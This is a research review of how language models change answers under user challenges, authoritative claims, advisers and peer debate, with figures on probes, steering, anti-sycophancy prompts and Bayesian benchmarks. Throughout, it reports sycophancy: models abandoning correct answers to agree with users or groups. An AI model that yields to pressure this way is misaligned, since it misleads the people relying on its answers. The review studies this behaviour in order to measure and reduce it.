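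Challenging a model's answer looks much worse in Tran's results than in Lee's, possibly because of the kind of question. A model that can't recall a name gains little from thinking longer, as Hussain and Nielbo found for recall subjects under group pressure. Tran's models also gave only short answers. On grade-school maths in the same short-answer format, asking again corrected 14 of 188 wrong answers, so the lack of written working may matter as much as the subject.

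Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide the best evidence that a user's challenge can have an effect beyond that of repeating the question. They replayed conversations in which a model answered, a user responded, and the model was asked for its answer again. Their control removed only the user's line, so the model still answered twice. In one set of questions, the model had to follow two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and compare the result with a threshold.

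Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its control replies. After four of the six polite messages of disagreement, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and 85% to 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. After a mild challenge, it abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. It switched 98% of the time when it showed no working.

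Disagreement prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do useful work that it usually didn't do when asked for the answer a second time. Huang and Zhang didn't test whether telling the model to recalculate, without pressuring it, would have had the same effect.

### Probes and steering

Lee also examined the models' internal activations with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict something from those activations. Lee first tried to predict, before the challenge, which right answers a model would abandon. The probability the model had given its answer already predicted this fairly well, and adding a probe improved the prediction in three of four runs. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the score rose from 0.797 to 0.841, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This model also abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given at least 90% probability, so low confidence did not explain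 every loss.

Lee used another probe to test whether abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones have something in common. Lee trained it only on questions the model had first answered wrongly, to distinguish the answers the model later corrected from those it kept, and then used it to predict which *right* answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe did better than chance in all three models tested and improved on predictions from confidence alone, but with 1,024 tokens it added nothing to those predictions.

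The activations came from just before the reply, so they were the same under both limits. A model with no room to reason seems to have a general tendency to change or keep its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. When it has more room, whether it changes its answer depends more on what it works out in the reply.

This helps to explain the results of Lee's test of *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it runs. The pattern was the average difference between cases where the model had kept a right answer and cases where it had abandoned one. At one setting, steering cut Qwen3-4B's harmful change rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Steering against a general tendency to change answers reduces both kinds of change.

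Lee then applied the pattern only where a classifier judged the first answer to be right. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the correct answers to decide where to apply it, so the difficulty was in identifying which first answers were right.

Lee ran these steering tests without letting the model reason, so they don't show that steering would also block corrections in full replies. In the one test with freely written replies, on OLMo-2 7B, the pattern had no more effect than a random one. The whole study also used only one wording for the challenge, which may matter because FlipFlop's losses varied threefold between wordings.

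### Sycophancy as a form of updating

The trade-off Lee found may have a more general cause. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when a model accepts a user's false claim, it is revising its answer in response to the prompt, as it must when the prompt contains new information such as a search result. On this account, factual sycophancy happens when a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight, and the model need not be seeking approval.

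One study tested four frontier models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by adding a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. The models were swayed more when the claim came from an expert, textbook or lookup tool than when it came from the user, which suggests that they don't accept such claims only to please the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a user and a credible source named different wrong answers, the models chose the source's answer more often.

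To test for approval-seeking directly, the researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. But the prompt always said that only correctness would count towards the score, which may have removed the reason to please anyone. A model that learned in training to agree with users could also keep doing so when no user is watching. Bito and colleagues did find that being observed had an effect, though in votes on matters of taste.

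Another result doesn't fit a pure updating account. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person, who would seem just as reliable.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections share a mechanism in two open models. In each model, they found 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy but also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third were in the original set. For comparison, the overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples, and about 1% when they selected for plain factual recall.

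In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) separated agreement with a wrong source from agreement with a wrong user in three open models. They removed patterns of activation associated with either a "verified source" or a user claiming expertise. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and agreement with a wrong user by 41.6.

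Together, these experiments support a weaker version of the updating account, in which sycophancy and useful updating share some mechanisms, but reducing one does not always reduce the other equally. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly reports that methods against sycophancy often reduce justified revision too, to a degree that varies with the model and task.

### Prompts against sycophancy

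Shapira and colleagues also tested two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The *reflective* prompt told the model to consider whether a user's claim "is actually correct before agreeing". The *assertive* prompt was longer and told it, among other things, not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". Neither prompt added a second pass, and the model had to answer with just an option letter.

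The table shows how often two small models gave way on science and common-sense questions.

| Model and form of pressure | No special prompt | Reflective | Assertive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claim or doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pushback after its answer | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pushback with a stated reason | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, claim or doubt | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
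| Qwen2.5-7B, pushback after its answer | 38.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pushback with a stated reason | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

The reflective prompt worked very well on Llama, unless the user claimed to have a reason. These reasons had little substance. For example, the user said that "the relevant principle" pointed to another option but didn't name the principle. Neither prompt helped Qwen2.5-7B much under any of these forms of pressure.

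Both prompts also lowered accuracy on some tests that contained no pressure. With the reflective prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on trivia. With the assertive prompt, Qwen's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 52.4% on MMLU and from 39.6% to 20.4% on trivia. Drops this large make either prompt hard to recommend for general use, although scores on MMLU-Pro barely changed.

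On the frontier models, the prompts reduced agreement with both the user and reliable sources, although they mentioned only the user. The two reductions were strongly correlated across models and prompts (0.87). On half of the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source gave the correct one, so some of the lost agreement would have corrected the model's errors.

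A milder instruction may have no effect. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With replies capped at 96 tokens, its harmful change rate fell from 7.9% to 7.3% and its correction rate rose from 13.4% to 14.2%, differences too small to matter.

### Questions of opinion

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can't measure a harmful change rate or a correction rate. They can still measure how far a model moves towards a user's view, and whether it moves further than it would if someone simply asked again. *BASIL* (2025) compares the movement with what the evidence justifies, using Bayes' rule to calculate how much new evidence should change a probability. By that standard, yielding to a user can accidentally bring a model that updates too little closer to the rational answer.

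Huang and Zhang asked models to judge 240 short moral stories acceptable or wrong, and used asking again as the control. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often four of their eleven frontier models changed their verdict when a user questioned it than in the control.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
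| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A model's response to a stated view was almost unrelated to its response to a bare challenge. Across ten models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. A single sycophancy score would therefore hide much about how a model responds to each.

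Models moved about 40 points more on stories where their repeated verdicts differed than on stories where their verdicts were always the same. But consistent verdicts could change too. Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to clean an open wound with water in all 21 of its initial answers, then called it wrong after the user said it was wrong.

The size of the disagreement also affects how far models move. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to place themselves on a seven-point scale between two sides of a moral dilemma, then showed them an argument for another position. Models moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards that position when it was one or two points away, and 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. If they were only agreeing with the user, they would presumably have moved the whole way. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports significant shifts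 on political claims after supporting or opposing arguments, although some positions hardly moved.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of revision after a user states a moral or political view. Huang and Zhang's control separates the user's influence from the effect of answering twice, but they didn't test whether a reflection prompt weakened that influence. Shapira and colleagues tested their two prompts on moral verdicts about personal conflicts. Without either prompt, Llama-3.1-8B reversed 33% of its verdicts under pressure from the user, compared with 18% under the reflective prompt and 14% under the assertive one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 54%, 48% and 61%, in the same order. These prompts instructed the models to be less agreeable, so the changes don't show what reconsidering alone would do.

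Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, had models reason step by step about moral questions before giving a first answer, rather than when revising one. They told the models that experts or a majority favoured one option, and used the answers supplied with a moral-judgement benchmark as the standard for which option was right. Reasoning made nine models more likely to follow both helpful and misleading endorsements, while an instruction to judge independently made them less likely to follow either.

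Without these instructions, the models followed helpful endorsements on moral questions 36.8% of the time and misleading ones 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan call this a failure to tell good pressure from bad. But the models had matched the benchmark's answers only 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, no better than guessing. If they couldn't identify the benchmark's answer, they couldn't follow only the endorsements that agreed with it.

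## Experiments on how a model weighs its first answer against advice

When a model revises an answer, it can usually see its earlier one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of seeing it by showing the model its first answer on some trials and hiding it on others. They also varied the advice the model received.

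The main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-choice questions, each about a city's latitude. A second prompt then introduced an adviser, described as another language model that was right 50% to 100% of the time. The adviser's answer matched Gemma's, differed from it, or was blanked out. The researchers told Gemma that it could change its answer and asked for a final choice. On half of the trials, they had replaced Gemma's first answer in the transcript with "xx".

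The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer. The 12% is worked out from the other figures.

| Adviser | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | 0% | Close to 0% |
| Gives no answer | 0% | About 12% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

Without advice, Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible, but gave a different one about one time in eight when it was hidden, because its output was partly random and the prompt had changed slightly. On a harder version of the task, GPT-4o changed its answer 0.7% of the time when the answer was visible and 35.2% of the time when it was hidden. A no-peer control therefore has to show or hide the first answer in the same way as the group condition. Otherwise, the two conditions will differ even if the group has no effect.

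The researchers invented the adviser and wrote its advice to match or oppose Gemma's answer, so the advice's true accuracy was unrelated to the accuracy stated in the prompt. Gemma's first answers were right about 75% of the time, so the opposing advice was wrong about 75% of the time. When Gemma changed 85 out of 100 answers, at most 25 of those changes could have corrected a mistake. At least 60 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and its accuracy fell to 40% or less.

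### Comparison with a Bayesian update

Changing 85% of answers isn't necessarily irrational, since Gemma had no way of knowing that the stated accuracies were false. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer, who combines its own confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy using Bayes' rule. If the model has confidence *p* in option B, and an adviser with accuracy *r* says A, then:

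confidence in B = (1 − *r*)*p* / [(1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the model is 80% confident in B, and the adviser, who is right 70% of the time, says A. The probability that B is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The probability that A and the adviser are both right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model's confidence in B should therefore fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and it should still answer B. If the adviser had said B, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%.

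The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, although the prompt said that both had trained on the same dataset.

The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far as it should have, close to the ideal ratio of 1. If the 2.58 ratio applied to the example above, confidence in B would fall to about 37% instead of 63%, and the model would switch to A.

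The ratio is undefined for an adviser who is right 50% of the time, because on a question with two options such an adviser is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. A clearer measure is the confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not. An ideal observer switches only when its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
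| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

So Gemma would usually abandon an answer it was 75% sure of when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed. These figures come from trials in which the first answer was hidden. The adviser's choice was then the only answer in the transcript, so Gemma may have simply copied it in some of the trials where it switched.

Showing a model its first answer had the opposite effect. With no advice, it left Gemma's confidence 21 points too high. The next table shows how this combined with opposing advice in four models. A positive error means the model kept more confidence in its first answer than Bayes' rule warranted.

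| Model | Changed answer, hidden | Changed answer, shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not available | Not available |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight both to their own answers and to advice that contradicts them. In the Gemma models, the two biases roughly cancelled out when the first answer was visible, as it is in an ordinary conversation. Gemma 3 12B even favored its first answer slightly too much. Its oversensitivity to contradiction appears only after subtracting the boost from seeing that answer, which leaves a ratio of 2.0. GPT-4o was the only model that clearly lost too much confidence in its first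 answer when that answer was visible.

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, switched answers more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

### Why a visible answer is hard to change

To test whether Gemma was copying its earlier answer without rereading the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do almost perfectly, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own right answers 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, even on such an easy task. That average covers every kind of advice, so the displayed answer may not be the only reason Gemma kept them.

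Another possible explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge the model has to recall. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues infer that models stick to an answer because it is their own. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer little weight.

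Later studies disagree about whether models favor an answer because it is their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that attribution made little difference when the model could see a full worked answer. Ni had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning, then placed that text before a note from "another participant" naming a wrong option. The text made the model less likely to abandon a right answer, whether the prompt presented it as the model's own or as someone else's. Perhaps ownership matters mainly when the visible answer is only a letter, as in Gemma's case, because a worked answer also contains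 an argument.

Ni also tested whether this protection makes correct advice less effective. On questions that Qwen had first answered wrongly, a one-sentence note with the right answer corrected 80% of the mistakes, but only 23% when the model could see its earlier reasoning and answer. A visible first answer can therefore lower both the harmful change rate and the correction rate.

Hiding a model's earlier reasoning does not reliably correct its answers. *AhaPro* (2026) describes a test on picture puzzles, without advice, in which researchers removed that reasoning before the model continued. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept its wrong answers 31.7 percentage points less often, and Qwen 3.8 Max 38.6 points less often. But the share of answers they corrected rose only slightly, and both made more errors on puzzles they had been getting right, though there were only 22 and 31 such puzzles.

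Some of the group experiments are hard to compare because Qu and colleagues left the first answer where the model could see it, and Hussain and Nielbo did not. The same reflection prompt may have quite different effects in these two settings.

### Evidence from newer models

Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Kawada and Kellis (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied twelve open models, including several from the newer Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, in more than ten million trials. They first measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer without advice. They then added one candidate answer to the prompt, as a user's statement or a tool's output, and measured the probabilities again.

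They describe the change with an equation for the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier the model considers one answer than another:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + effect of the evidence

An ideal observer has a *w* of 1, because it adds new evidence to its prior belief without discounting that belief. In nine models doing arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a *w* of 0.4, a model that considered its first answer nine times as likely as the alternative would treat it as only 2.4 times as likely, even before taking the evidence into account. *w* was lower when the candidate came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85).

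Underweighting its own view could explain part of the model's overreaction to opposing advice. In the earlier example, a *w* of 0.4 would lower confidence in B from 80% to 43% when the adviser disagreed, but leave it at 80% when the adviser agreed. Gemma 3's confidence rose about as much as it should after agreeing advice, so it must also have given the advice too much weight.

Kawada and Kellis add that how persuasive a wrong answer is depends on the model reading it. When someone else proposed Gemma-4-31B's own most common wrong answer, the model accepted it 65.4% of the time, compared with only 6.4% for comparable wrong answers. The two-option latitude questions could not show this difference because they left only one alternative to propose. This means that advice is most likely to mislead a model during revision when it repeats a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

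Showing models a wrong answer that was close to correct raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved.

The study also used satisfiability puzzles, on which self-critique had worked well for Stav and colleagues, to test whether models that can check an answer do so when given one. When asked only to judge a proposed solution, with room to work, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. But when asked to solve the puzzle with a wrong solution in the prompt, all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when checking but adopted every one when solving. These results are a good argument for explicitly asking a model to check an answer, although the researchers tested checking and solving in separate prompts and did not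 have the model revise its answer after a check.

Longer reasoning helped one model, Gemma-4-31B, resist wrong advice. On circuit and gene-reading problems, it adopted 45% of wrong answers when it reasoned briefly and 21% when it reasoned at length. Most of the other models used very little of the space they had for reasoning.

These results support the claim that models give too little weight to their own view when they receive contrary evidence. They don't test the effect of seeing a first answer, because Kawada and Kellis never showed the models one. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be much harder to sway. Ni cites Kumar and Chopra's finding that a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

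### What a model still represents after giving in

A model that switches to a wrong answer may have lost the information behind the right one, or it may still have that information and not use it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for it in the activations of four open models. (This is a different Ni.)

One experiment used facts that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". To answer Madrid, a model must first identify Spain, which the researchers call the *bridge*. The model completed the statement alone, then read the same wrong answer, such as Rome, from three scripted peers, and completed the statement again. The bridge never appeared in the conversation, so the model could not have copied it from there.

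The researchers applied the *Jacobian lens* just before the second answer. This method translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. The researchers measured how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 words or parts of words, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated entity. A score of zero means the bridge ranked there no more often than the unrelated entity.

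The table gives this score for cases in which the model had answered correctly alone and then given in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer shown | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, shown | Bridge score, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

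All four models still represented the bridge after they switched to the group's answer, even when their first answer was hidden. They must have worked out the bridge again from the question.

The first two columns show that the finding about visible answers also holds under group pressure for three of the models. These models gave in less often when they could see their first answer, and the difference was very large for Qwen3.5-4B. Llama gave in more often when it could see its first answer, possibly because it was the only model tested in a chat format, with the peers' statements in the user's turn.

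A model may represent the bridge without believing it, and the representation may not affect the answer. To test whether it could, the researchers strengthened the bridge's pattern in the activations of models that had given in to the advice. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they used an unrelated bridge. Strengthening the pattern had essentially no effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, so the gains for the Qwen models are probably somewhat inflated.

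The scores are also a poor basis for ranking the models. Ni and Zou chose different layers for each model and changed the selection rule between models, though they recorded each choice before running the main tests. Much of the signal was faint. When only the top 10 words were counted instead of the top 100, the score with the first answer visible was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others. A low score also doesn't show that a model has dropped its premise. Scores were low too when a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer, presumably because they didn't have to work out their own.

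The study tested whether the lens could improve a group's decision. Three copies of each model discussed up to 400 facts, and the study then counted the answers their activations favoured instead of the ones they gave. After the first round of discussion, this was no more accurate than an ordinary vote for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the answers the copies gave. The study did not test whether a reflection prompt would lead a model back to the answer it had abandoned.

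## Group discussions compared with revision alone

In a *debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A model that switches to a peer's answer may have conformed, or it may have reconsidered the question and reached the same answer independently. Such coincidences are likely because the peers are often copies of the same model and tend to alternate between the same few answers.

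Experiments on people have the same problem. In one common design, volunteers rate the attractiveness of faces, see how a group supposedly rated each one, and rate the faces again half an hour later. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, repeated this with 13 students but never showed them the group's ratings. The students still appeared to move towards those ratings when the data were analysed in the usual way. This was because the computer had mostly set the group's rating above a student's low ratings and below the high ones, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. When Yu and Chen controlled for the initial ratings, the effect disappeared.

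In a follow-up, *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) showed group ratings to half of their 54 volunteers. Both halves moved towards the group ratings, but those who saw them moved further. Part of the effect was therefore real conformity.

A no-peer control allows the same comparison for models. The researcher runs the second round twice from the same first answer, once with the peers' answers and once without, and keeps everything else the same. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes such a control for numerical estimates, in which the last message is only a request to reconsider.

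The revision-only control is especially important when researchers study only the questions on which copies of a model disagree. The model's answers to those questions already vary from copy to copy, so many would change on a second attempt even without a discussion.

### Five copies of GPT-4o

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these had complete records, which gave 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question.

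For each pair, Hao and colleagues ran three separate second rounds. In one, the copy saw only its own previous answer. In another, it also saw its four peers' answers, and in the last, it saw the peers' reasoning as well. All three prompts ended with the same instruction to reconsider the question.

The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when revising alone, 46.8% after seeing the peers' answers and 50.6% after also seeing the peers' reasoning. Without the revision-alone control, all 2,436 changes made after seeing the peers' answers could have been mistaken for conformity. In 1,342 of those cases, the copy also changed its answer when revising alone, though not always to the same answer.

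Hao and colleagues count a change as *strict conformity* only if the copy kept its answer when revising alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened with 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same when the copy revised alone.

Of the answers that changed during revision alone, 581 stayed the same when the copy could see its peers' answers. Peers who agree with a model may stop it from changing its answer. Subtracting one overall rate from the other would have missed this and suggested a much smaller effect, of about 10 points.

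The 29.3% figure is also uncertain because Hao and colleagues ran the solo condition only once for each pair. GPT-4o's answers varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. When it answered 198 GPQA questions three times from identical fresh prompts, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Some of the 960 answers would probably have changed on another solo attempt. However, the definition excludes any copy that changed its answer alone, even if its peers would also have swayed it. A second solo run would show how many of the "stable" answers change.

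The changes went in all directions:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When the copies revised alone, they changed 23.6% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22.2% of their wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if it starts below about 48%. On these disputed questions, accuracy started at 36.9% and rose to 42.2% with revision alone. It rose to 44.5% when the copies saw their peers' answers, and to 45.9% when they saw the peers' reasoning as well.

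On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, changed 11.9% and 74.1% of their answers when revising alone. One model's solo change rate therefore cannot be used to estimate another's. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' answers. Even so, it adopted a peer's answer in about 39% of the cases where its answer had been stable alone, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These last two percentages come from only 437 and 621 stable answers.

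### The group's final answer

The extra gains from discussion disappeared when the copies of the model voted. The table covers all 4,900 questions, but the copies revised only the disputed ones, which reduced the computation needed for a second round.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy, one answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
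| Vote after self-revision | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion used 57% more tokens than self-revision and was no more accurate. The majority answer was right after discussion but wrong after self-revision on 107 questions, and the reverse was true on another 107. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so a large benefit from discussion is unlikely in this setting.

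Individual copies got more answers right after discussion. However, when a copy joins a majority that is already right, the average individual score rises but the vote doesn't change.

Hao and colleagues tested one round of discussion among identical copies. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used ten copies of a model and two rounds of revision after the first answer, and also found no benefit from discussion. On hard science, maths and accounting questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% after self-revision and 60.7% after discussion. Across three small models and two tests, discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision and was never significantly more accurate.

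Another control replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. On maths problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% with this control and 58.8% with real debate. Real debate may have scored lower because it spread the peers' mistakes, though Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated solutions might also have contained useful arithmetic steps.

### Whether the peers had a right answer to offer

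A discussion can correct a mistake most easily when at least one member of the group has the right answer. In the study by Hao and colleagues, copies gave 1,811 wrong answers that did not change when they revised alone. None of the four peers had the right answer in 891 of these cases, and most of the peers had it in only 205.

The copies showed some ability to choose well when at least one peer was right. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers shared the copy's own answer, copies adopted a right answer in 33.1% of the cases where one was available, and abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one in 24.4%.

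To test the effect of correct peers more directly, the researchers wrote the four peers' answers themselves for 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly.

| Correct peers | GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

The first correct peer replaced the one peer whose wrong answer differed from the others', so three peers agreed on the same wrong answer both before and after the change. The 8.4-point gain is therefore the effect of adding one correct peer while the wrong majority stays the same. The later steps also broke up that majority and created a correct one, which probably explains why their gains were much larger.

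Hao and colleagues also tested how much a peer's argument matters. They chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and showed it one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no argument, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that could have defended any option, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible argument about the question. Generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer, but a specific argument raised its rate from 20.0% to 37.2%. The specific arguments were longer than the generic text, so some of the effect may come from length.

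### Telling copies not to follow the group

Hao and colleagues then tried a prompt that told a copy to change its answer only if it could find a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong. Among cases in which the copy had been right and stable alone, they applied the prompt to the fifth most at risk from peers. The share of right answers lost fell from 57.5% to 42.9%. But choosing these cases required knowing the correct answers. Because every first answer was right, the test also could not show whether the prompt would stop copies from correcting wrong answers.

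A usable version has to choose cases without using an answer key. The researchers ranked all 5,200 pairs by features such as the copy's confidence and the number of peers who agreed with it. These features predicted fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer (a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance), but predicted harmful adoptions much less well (0.66).

The prompt reduced harmful adoptions by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1 when applied to the top fifth of this ranking. Switches from one wrong answer to another fell by 5.5 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0. Like the reflection sentence that Hussain and Nielbo tested, the prompt made copies less likely to adopt others' answers, whether right or wrong.

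### Seven judges of computer code

Groups of models also judge other models' work. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers label 600 programs as correct or incorrect, first independently and then in three rounds of debate. In each debate round, each model received the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each. Shu ran every program on a full set of tests to establish which worked.

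The table covers the 291 programs on which all seven judges gave readable verdicts in every round.

| Round | Unanimous | Votes of 4 to 3 | Verdicts changed since the previous round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 39.5% | 10 | Not applicable |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| Second debate round | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Third debate round | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

Almost all the agreement appeared in the first round of debate. The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. A smaller test on 141 maths problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

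In the first round of debate about code, 96.3% of verdict changes were towards the majority that the judge had just seen. This is weak evidence of conformity because there were only two possible verdicts, so an outvoted judge could not change its verdict without joining the majority.

### Where the agreement came from

Shu repeated the first debate round under other conditions, starting each time from the same independent verdicts. The next table uses the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition. The unanimity rates in the last two rows come from Shu's other figures.

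| What the judges received | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the rise under full debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

The judges were unanimous on 43.2% of the programs before any revision or discussion. Revising alone therefore produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity. One likely reason is that many of the initial dissents were slips, and correcting a slip meant moving to the verdict most of the other judges had given.

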